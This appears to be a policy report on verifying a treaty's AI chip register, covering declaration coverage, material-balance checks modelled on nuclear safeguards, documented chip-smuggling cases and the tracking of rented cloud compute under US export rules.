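Five filings from the largest hyperscalers would cover about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Ownership of Nvidia's hardware is less concentrated. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for only about half of its data-centre revenue, so the other half came from a much longer list of buyers.

There is little public data on owners beyond the largest ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no full breakdown and assigns a "significant minority" of compute to "Other" customers, meaning those outside China that are neither big cloud companies nor leading AI developers. The next table therefore uses invented numbers to continue the curve for the illustrative stock of 30 million H100-equivalents. Only the 71 percent for the first group and the 10 percent for Chinese owners come from Epoch's estimates.

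| Owners added | New filings | H100-equivalents per filing | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest hyperscalers | 5 | 4.3 million | 71% |
| Other large clouds and AI developers | 20 | 150,000 | 81% |
| Chinese owners | 50 | 60,000 | 91% |
| Medium-sized owners | 200 | 8,000 | 96.3% |
| Small owners | 1,000 | 800 | 99.0% |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 50 | 100% |

The first 75 filings cover 91 percent of the world's AI compute. The next eight percentage points take 1,200 more filings, and the last point takes another 6,000. Beyond about 91 percent, an average new filing adds less than 0.03 percentage points.

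To reach 99 percent without the last group, every other owner would have to declare every chip. If small and medium-sized owners left out just 5 percent of their compute, coverage would reach only 98.6 percent, even if the hyperscalers declared everything. Many of these smaller owners would be universities, start-ups and regional hosting companies with no experience of arms-control inspections.

MIRI draws a similar curve for clusters. It assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few big clusters hold most of the chips, so authorities would register most chips quickly but most clusters slowly. MIRI fits this distribution to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. But those data missed most of the world's capacity, and public sources are more likely to mention a giant cluster than a small one, so the tail of small clusters could be a good deal larger than the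 fitted curve implies.

### Errors in an honest inventory

Even a company that wants to declare everything will get some of it wrong. Suppose it owns a million chips, of which 1 percent are spares in storerooms, 1 percent have failed and are waiting for repair, and 0.5 percent are moving between sites (all illustrative). If it compiles its declaration from the software that manages its running machines, it will omit these chips and report 975,000. The same error at all five hyperscalers would leave out more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8 percent of the illustrative world stock.

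Other errors make individual entries wrong without changing the total, as when a technician replaces a failed chip and the register still lists the old serial number instead of the new one. A company may also count its servers and multiply by eight to get its number of chips, so a server with a dead or missing chip still counts as eight.

The remedy for missing spares is a physical count of stock on the cut-off date, with shipments frozen for a day or two. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip counts as working until the Coalition Technical Body certifies its destruction, and owners may not scrap chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. This closes a loophole, but owners would have to store and guard a growing pile of dead hardware until someone came to certify it.

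The draft's rule on transfers looks less practical. Owners must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. If 5 percent of a company's million chips failed each year, it would replace about 137 a day and send many of the failed ones back to the manufacturer. Inspectors could hardly approve each shipment. A standing permission for repairs, with a daily log of the serial numbers of chips coming in and going out, would probably work better.

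### States and armies that stay out

Declarations can cover only the compute whose holders agree to declare it. Any state, company or army with more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute can therefore make 99 percent coverage impossible by refusing.

An agreement between only the United States and China would fall well short, because together they have about 82 percent of AI compute. The remaining 5.4 million H100-equivalents of the illustrative stock are in other countries. The US government could order American companies to declare the chips they own abroad, but it couldn't order the host countries to let inspectors in. Several of those countries probably have more than 1 percent of the stock each. Data centres in Johor and Batam grew by the equivalent of 2.3 percent of the illustrative stock in the first ten months of 2026 alone.

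Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, and their draft denies AI chips to those that refuse. That would stop a holdout from getting more chips but wouldn't affect the ones it already had.

Military chips raise the same problem inside the treaty. Article V of the draft covers every cluster above the limit within a state's jurisdiction and makes no exception for armed forces, though governments may well demand one. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulty in regulating mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons. Unlike those devices, military data centres stay in one place, but some of the same secrecy surrounds them.

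If the American and Chinese armed forces each exempted 0.5 percent of the world's compute, they would use up the whole 1 percent margin. Negotiators could then redefine the target as 99 percent of *civilian* compute, and would probably reach it sooner, but neither government would know what compute the other's military had. Military exemptions aren't inevitable, though. New START covered only military hardware, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare military stockpiles. A treaty could let an army declare the number and location of its chips without disclosing their purpose. MIRI points out that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through suppliers who keep records.

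### Why owners might withhold data

A government's most serious worry may be that a register of data centres is also a list of targets. MIRI says consolidating chips has the advantage of making them easier to watch and disable, and its draft permits cyber or military strikes on a state that keeps trying to build superintelligence. The worry is weaker for the largest sites, which satellites can see anyway, and stronger for small or military ones. More generally, War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value, and that better AI analysis lets the other side infer more from the same data.

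Companies have their own reasons not to declare their chips. Competitors could use an exact chip count to work out how fast a company can train its next model, and many data centres have promised their tenants confidentiality. Some owners would also be admitting to a crime by declaring their chips. MIRI estimates that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, which is 0.3 to 3.3 percent of the illustrative stock. Few of the people involved would come forward without an amnesty, which the US government would have to agree to because the smuggling broke American law.

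One reply is to keep the filings confidential. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, had a classified agreement for exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. *OHGOOD* would make the chip register public by default, on the grounds that openness builds trust and that the locations of nuclear reactors are already public. A reasonable compromise might be to publish national totals and show site-level entries only to the other parties' inspectors. A state could also hand over an encrypted list, so that it couldn't change the entries later, and unlock only those that inspectors chose.

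Reciprocal access also helps, since each side gets the same kind of access that it gives. The exchange wouldn't be quite equal, because the United States has about seven times as much compute to expose, while China would give up more secrecy, as outsiders know less about its data centres.

The third incentive is access to chips, which the United States already uses. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that for the United Arab Emirates, only companies approved in advance can avoid the licence. Such offers influence buyers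 who want more American chips, but have little effect on governments content with the chips they have or Chinese companies that can buy from Huawei.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning a law that would create something like a national declaration. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each site is and which companies are behind it. Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 had started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then shipped them out again.

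The plan soon proved narrower than a treaty would need. It will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. A data centre full of Huawei chips might therefore have nothing to declare. The government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027. The ministry still had no details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, since nobody had required operators to disclose such things and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Tan advised setting up a secure and confidential reporting channel first.

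Electricity figures can reveal a gross mismatch, such as a site that imported thousands of GPUs and draws hardly any power, but they can't replace a count of the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, though neither necessarily draws its rated power in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100s or 25,000 B200s. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

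On December 1, Malaysian minister Johari told parliament that the country had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Nvidia and the companies that build its servers presumably have most of those names in their sales records.

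## Checking declarations against production and trade records

Malaysia's request to the United States is a small version of a check that a treaty body would have to run on the whole world, the material balance:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips verifiably scrapped − chips declared and found

Checking declarations against production and trade records is a method developed by nuclear inspectors, and it lets officials learn that chips are missing without knowing where they went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because those may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings, so a developer that cheats might not need a large site, but all its chips would still have to come through the same narrow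 supply chain.

### Errors in the balance

Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers have produced 32 million H100-equivalents and owners have scrapped 2 million, so 30 million should still exist. If owners declare 29.7 million and inspectors find every one, that still leaves 300,000, or 1 percent, unaccounted for.

That answer depends on the accuracy of the production and scrapping figures. A 5 percent error in outsiders' revenue-based estimate of production would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the gap they are looking for. Errors of this size can happen even when no one is hiding chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners.

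Exact records from the makers would remove most of the production error. Scrapping would then be the main problem, because few owners have ever had to prove that they destroyed a chip. A 15 percent error in the count of 2 million scrapped chips is 300,000 chips, which again equals the whole 1 percent.

The threshold for an alarm has to allow for this error. If 300,000 is the standard deviation of the balance (the typical size of its error), an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only when the apparent gap reached 900,000, or 3 percent of the world's stock. If the errors also follow a bell curve, it would go off by accident about once in 700 balances.

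| H100-equivalents really missing | Share of world stock | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 500,000 | 1.7% | 9% |
| 900,000 | 3% | 50% |
| 1.4 million | 4.7% | 95% |

This alarm would miss a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size in the AI Futures Project's scenario, ten times out of eleven. Officials could lower the threshold to about 1.65 standard deviations and detect such a project half the time. But then one in twenty balances based on honest declarations would lead to a false accusation, which is probably too many for two governments that already distrust each other.

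Instead of estimating how many chips have been scrapped, the treaty body could use serial numbers and treat every chip without proof of destruction as missing. If owners could prove 85 percent of their scrapping, the gap would start at 300,000 chips even if everyone was honest. But officials would have a list of specific chips and could question the last known owner of each.

Growth in the total stock also reduces the share of chips in doubt. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year and owners document all new scrapping, 300,000 doubtful old chips would fall from 1 percent of the total to about 0.4 percent in a year. A cheat might still have all 300,000, though they would be older and slower than most.

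### The records from foundry to resale

Each company that handles a chip keeps some record of it, and the records get worse as the chip gets closer to its user.

| Stage | Main record | Why it may not match the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers processed and working dies (pieces of silicon) for each customer | Customers can store dies for years |
| Packaging | Dies and memory received, finished chips shipped | Some chips fail testing |
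| Server assembly | Chips in each server, and its first buyer | The buyer may be an intermediary |
| Export | Value, destination and type of goods | Descriptions are broad and sometimes false |
| Resale | Private invoices and delivery notes | Nobody collects them |

A treaty's balance should start with dies rather than finished chips, because stored dies can be made into chips later. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect. It also reports that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules. TSMC's records would show how many dies it made, but they might not show who the real customer was.

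Outsiders have only estimates for packaging, such as Epoch AI's, which give memory in dollars, so converting that to a number of chips requires guessing the price. The memory makers could supply the real quantities.

After that, Nvidia can no longer directly track many of its chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains that Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through intermediaries. In late 2024 Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, which suggests that Nvidia did not have a complete register of current owners.

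Customs data cover the next step, but they are a better record of the value of shipments than of the number of chips. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The increase could have come from new Malaysian data centres or from goods passing through to other countries, and the export total doesn't show which.

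Comparing two countries' records of the same trade is more informative. China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded server exports to China differ by $3.2 billion. That would buy about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for one large smuggling case. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that all of the money was spent on AI servers.

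Customs descriptions can also be false. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a shipment of 72 servers declared as computer parts and found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). A balance based on customs paperwork would have missed these chips.

Serial numbers can link a resold server to its original sale. Dell sold 22 servers with Nvidia's H800 chips to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, and Bloomberg reported that they ended up with a company in Shanghai. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes how Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a source familiar with Dell's sale. It is still unclear how the servers got there. Aperia denies wrongdoing. Singapore has charged Aperia's chief executive, who has pleaded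 not guilty, with defrauding server suppliers. With a register, an inspector could have run the same check in minutes for any server in any declared hall.

### How nuclear inspectors treat a gap

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used material balances for decades. At a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, as liquid or powder, inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, rather than treating any gap as theft.

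At large plants, this means a large loss could go undetected. A reprocessing plant the size of Japan's Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Under the IAEA's usual assumption for such plants, the standard deviation of the balance is about 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. A loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb. Better instruments can reduce the error, and more frequent balances can reveal a sudden loss sooner, but some error will always remain.

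Small errors can also add up over time. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its older Tokai plant had come up 206 kilograms short of plutonium over some 25 years, about 3 percent of the amount processed. Officials attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the spent fuel had contained. Inspectors therefore supplement the balance with cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved material out. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same combination for chips, with a physical count followed by security cameras.

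Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium solution in one important respect. Inspectors can count them one by one, as they do sealed fuel assemblies, and expect the numbers to match exactly. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,990, either ten chips are missing or the paperwork is wrong, and better instruments would not explain the difference.

The comparison is less reassuring for the world total. A nuclear plant has a fence and known entrances, and its operators can test their instruments against samples of known weight. The error in a chip balance comes mostly from years of missing paperwork at thousands of companies. Nobody can test that error in the same way, so the 15 percent error in scrapping is a guess. The error also may not be random, because an owner who wants to hide chips has an incentive to report them as scrapped.

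The IAEA limits such problems by dividing the nuclear industry into small areas and keeping a separate balance for each. A treaty body could do the same for each chip factory, server builder and data centre. A gap of 5,000 chips would be hard to notice in a world total of 30 million, but obvious at a server builder that handled 100,000 that quarter.

### Chips smuggled to China

Chip smuggling shows how well today's records work when someone tries to evade them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so courts, journalists and researchers have been looking for chips that went there anyway.

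The strongest evidence comes from guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, admitted to smuggling in a scheme involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the funding to companies and individuals with ties to China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the paperwork listed goods such as "adapter modules". Far fewer chips may get through than an admitted case suggests. The authorities stopped part of this traffic, and Epoch counts only 1,776 of Hsu's chips as having reached China.

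In a much larger case, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts. The charges against the other two are still allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, when the real Super Micro servers had already gone to China. An inspector who only counted servers would have found that the total matched the records. To rule out dummies, inspectors would have to read identifiers from working chips and compare them with the manufacturer's list.

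Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 282,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases by the end of 2025. Super Micro's servers, at about 141,000, and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, at about 111,000, make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. If the Megaspeed allegation were false, the total would fall to about 171,000.

To estimate how much was really smuggled, Epoch worked from both ends of the trade:

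- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Epoch discounts the alleged cases for false claims and for chips that never arrived, then scales up for smuggling that nobody noticed. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each probably handles, then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. The median is 700,000.

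The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because both depend on press investigations and may count some of the same chips.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk later extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The 450,000 *chips* Tavenner cites may be ChinaTalk's figure with the unit changed from H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's count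 of physical chips was about 378,000.

Public records alone reveal very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The Super Micro indictment alone covers nearly 200 times the value of those shipments.

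If China declared its smuggled chips under a treaty, worldwide declarations would match production. If it didn't, the chips would appear as a gap of about 2.2 percent of the illustrative stock, using Epoch's median estimate. That is below the 3 percent needed to trigger the alarm.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case is the closest so far to a public material balance for a single company. Trade records analysed by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had visited the company's data centres and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap was about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

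Nvidia's explanation changed as outsiders compared the figures. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. When Bloomberg asked about the gap in December, Nvidia said it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips that was. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's hardware.

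No public evidence proves that the missing chips went to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and American agents and Singapore police inspected a Megaspeed site in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the joint statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* announces no charges. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that it was or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The blacklisting doesn't establish that diversion took place.

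Reuters has also reviewed internal Megaspeed documents that record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. The documents don't show any of the hardware reaching China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Some of the contracts let customers use chips in overseas data centres, which American rules mostly allowed until November. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says that Singapore closed its own investigation without taking action against the company.

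Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's most advanced processors that November. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department permitted shipments to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Whatever the explanation, a company can evidently keep receiving a supplier's chips after the supplier has decided to stop selling to it.

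In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had stopped sales after it was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. He denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips.

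The senators were sceptical, partly because Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Lawmakers also said that Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted Huang in testimony the day before (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). These are politicians' accusations, and the investigations are still open. Huang promised a new chief compliance officer and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*).

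The problem with using Megaspeed's balance as a model for a treaty is that Nvidia, which sold the chips, also counted them and reported the count to the government. An independent inspector with the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips could have visited the warehouses and settled most of the question in a few weeks. The American export agency would struggle to do this routinely because, as Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Avellar suggests accrediting private auditors to share the work, but no such accreditation exists yet.

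### Production inside China

The checks described so far depend on chipmakers whose records the United States or its partners could demand. Outsiders can't see the records of Huawei or the factories that supply it, and outsiders' estimates of its output differ widely. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 alone was 132,000, which would come to 528,000 over four quarters, well above that range. The two estimates may use different measures, and some of the chips sold in 2025 may have contained stockpiled dies.

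The uncertainty is small on a world scale because Huawei's output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. The Institute for Progress range spans 245,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.8 percent of the illustrative world stock but about 8 percent of China's share. An American government that wanted 99 percent coverage of China's chips couldn't confirm it with estimates this uncertain, even if China declared everything honestly.

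Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so foreign memory makers' sales records could provide an upper bound on how many advanced chips China has built. The bound would be loose, because it would have to allow for old stockpiles and memory made in China.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run. Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA analysed samples from the site and found signs of several runs, so the declaration was wrong, though the samples couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. Chips leave no such chemical trace, but inspectors might be able to use their serial numbers instead. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers stamped on captured tanks. Their estimate for June 1941 was 244 tanks, much closer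 to the 271 later found in German records than the 1,550 estimated by ordinary intelligence.

The simplest way to estimate production from serial numbers is to take the highest number seen, add that number divided by the sample size, and subtract one. If inspectors examined 1,000 Huawei chips and the highest number was 400,000, they would estimate that Huawei had made about 400,400 chips. This only works if the factory numbers its chips in sequence and the inspectors see a fair sample. A government that was hiding chips would choose which ones to show, so American officials would still want to see the production records at Huawei and its chip factories. China would presumably ask for the same access to Nvidia and TSMC.

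## Tracking rented and cloud-hosted compute

Even a complete count of the world's chips wouldn't show who was using them. Most leading AI developers train on chips that belong to someone else, and a rented chip can stay in one rack for years while its users change from week to week. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the case that American officials have recently tried to address, in which a customer in a restricted country remotely rents an American chip that sits legally in an overseas data centre and never moves.

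A treaty body would have to track whether chips have been declared separately from how they are used. An inspector can read a chip's serial number to determine whether it has been declared. Finding out who is using the chip, and how much, requires records of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which only the companies that rent out the chips have.

China's total already depends a good deal on whether compute is counted by where it is located or by who uses it. Chinese companies rent a fifth of their compute abroad, about 750,000 H100-equivalents in the illustrative world stock. A register arranged by location would list those chips under Malaysia, Indonesia and other host countries. The register would include every chip, but an American official who read only China's entry would underestimate the compute Chinese companies use by 20 percent.

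### A cluster with six parties

Suppose 10,000 H100s are in a data centre in Malaysia (every company in this example except Nvidia is invented). Nvidia made the chips, and an Irish investment fund bought and legally owns them. A Malaysian property company owns the building, and a Singapore cloud company runs the machines. The cloud company rents 4,000 of the chips to its own customers by the hour and leases the other 6,000 to a Japanese reseller. The reseller sublets 5,000 to a Chinese video-app company and 1,000 to smaller customers.

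If a treaty told everyone who "holds" AI chips to declare them, the result would depend on how each company read the word.

| Party | Chips it might declare | Why it might declare none |
|---|---|---|
| Irish fund | 10,000 | It regards the purchase as a loan to the cloud company |
| Malaysian landlord | 10,000 | It supplies only space, power and cooling |
| Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | It doesn't own the machines |
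| Japanese reseller | 6,000 | It has never touched a chip |
| Chinese app company | 5,000 | It buys a service, not hardware |

If all five companies declare, the register will count 10,000 chips as 41,000. If they all follow the last column, the cluster will be missing from the register even though no one lied. Governments could also leave it out, because the companies would file in five countries and each government might assume that another had recorded it.

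Double counting can also hide missing chips. If the world's declarations add up to the expected 30 million chips but 600,000 of the entries are duplicates, then 600,000 real chips are undeclared, and the material balance still shows no gap. Only comparing serial numbers would reveal the problem.

When American regulators set up an approval scheme for data centres in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, they recognised that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the hardware, secure the software and use the compute, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

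The simplest remedy is to make one party responsible for declaring each chip. That party should probably be the operator, here the Singapore cloud company, because it holds the machines and can read their serial numbers. The legal owner is a worse choice because a refinancing can change the owner overnight while the machines stay where they are. The fund and the landlord would still file, but only to confirm which operator is responsible for which chips, and their filings would not count toward the total. If no operator came forward, the duty would fall on the landlord, because the building can't be moved. When one operator hands machines to another, both would sign for the same serial numbers on the same date.

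Under that rule, the cluster appears once, as 10,000 chips in Malaysia. The entry would not change if a German hospital took over the Chinese company's 5,000 chips.

### What the provider can see

A cloud provider already collects a fair amount of information about its customers, mostly so that it can charge them. Its billing system records which account rented which machines and for how long. Its power meters show whether those machines are busy or idle, and its network equipment shows how much data goes in and out and how much the machines exchange with one another.

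How much the provider knows about a customer's identity varies more. Someone renting a single chip may need only a credit card. A company that leases thousands usually signs a contract, so the provider can ask for its registration papers, its ultimate parent company and the names of the people who control it. Banks call this "know your customer". A useful check for compute would also cover whether the customer plans to rent the chips out again, which banks have less need to know.

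In the example, the cloud company's records cover all 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month but include the final customer's name for only 40 percent of them. For the other 60 percent, the billing system lists a Japanese reseller as the customer. The reseller could supply the final customers' names, but it has little reason to tell a supplier who its best customers are.

Cloud providers see little of what customers do on rented machines. Customers often rent whole servers and install their own software, and their contracts usually forbid the provider to look inside. Newer chips can also encrypt a customer's data while processing it, so the provider can't read it. To find out what the chips compute, engineers would have to install additional equipment in the data centre.

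A treaty register also needs a rule for how far down the chain of users to go. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe uses some compute, but nobody would want that person in the register. The register could sensibly stop at the party that chooses which program the chips run. That rule works well for training but less well for AI agents, because a company could hire thousands of agents from an AI developer and never appear as a tenant of any data centre.

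Many large customers rent from several providers at once, for ordinary reasons such as price and availability. Each provider sees a medium-sized tenant and has no way of knowing how much that customer rents elsewhere. Even honest providers with excellent records can't work out a customer's total compute from those records alone.

Many central banks keep credit registers because a bank can't see what a borrower owes to other banks. The euro area's register, AnaCredit, collects data on individual loans to companies and other organisations once a borrower owes a bank €25,000 or more, and it identifies borrowers consistently across countries. A compute register could similarly collect each customer's monthly chip-hours and ultimate parent from providers, without providers having to see one another's reports. Its accuracy would still depend on identity checks, since a customer using two unconnected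 company names would appear as two.

### The American rule of January 2026

The United States now requires exporters to identify some remote users, but only for certain chips and for users with ties to certain countries or territories. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, after previously refusing nearly all of them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to get from the buyer, and list, the names of intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is.

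The buyer must also explain how it screens customers and keeps out military users. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the agency's agreement before passing models trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application.

The list is a limited record of use. It names customers but doesn't give amounts, and because it is written before any chips arrive, it covers only the customers the buyer expects to have. It would also omit a German customer of the same Chinese data centre.

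### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must check whether companies or citizens of those countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

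"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from a law firm. TPP is the export rules' measure of a chip's speed, which the agency introduced in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

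The 2 is there because multiplying and adding count as two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, it runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. The aggregate is the sum over all the chips, as the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile explain. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, which TechCrunch rounded to 750.

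| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The export rules use whichever bit length gives a chip its highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, so it counts as 3.8 H100s under the rules but about 2.5 in Epoch AI's 8-bit unit. In Epoch's unit, the American threshold is therefore about 760 H100-equivalents for most chips and about 500 for B300s. A treaty that borrowed the threshold would have to specify which conversion applies.

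TPP also measures speed without counting how long the chips run. A customer that has 1,000 H100s for one day is above the threshold, while one that runs 700 all year is below it, despite getting more than 250 times as many chip-hours. By the figures in MIRI's draft, 700 H100s would reach the amount of training that the draft bans in about 17 days. So the threshold may suit the American aim of keeping Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, but it is far too high for a treaty like MIRI's.

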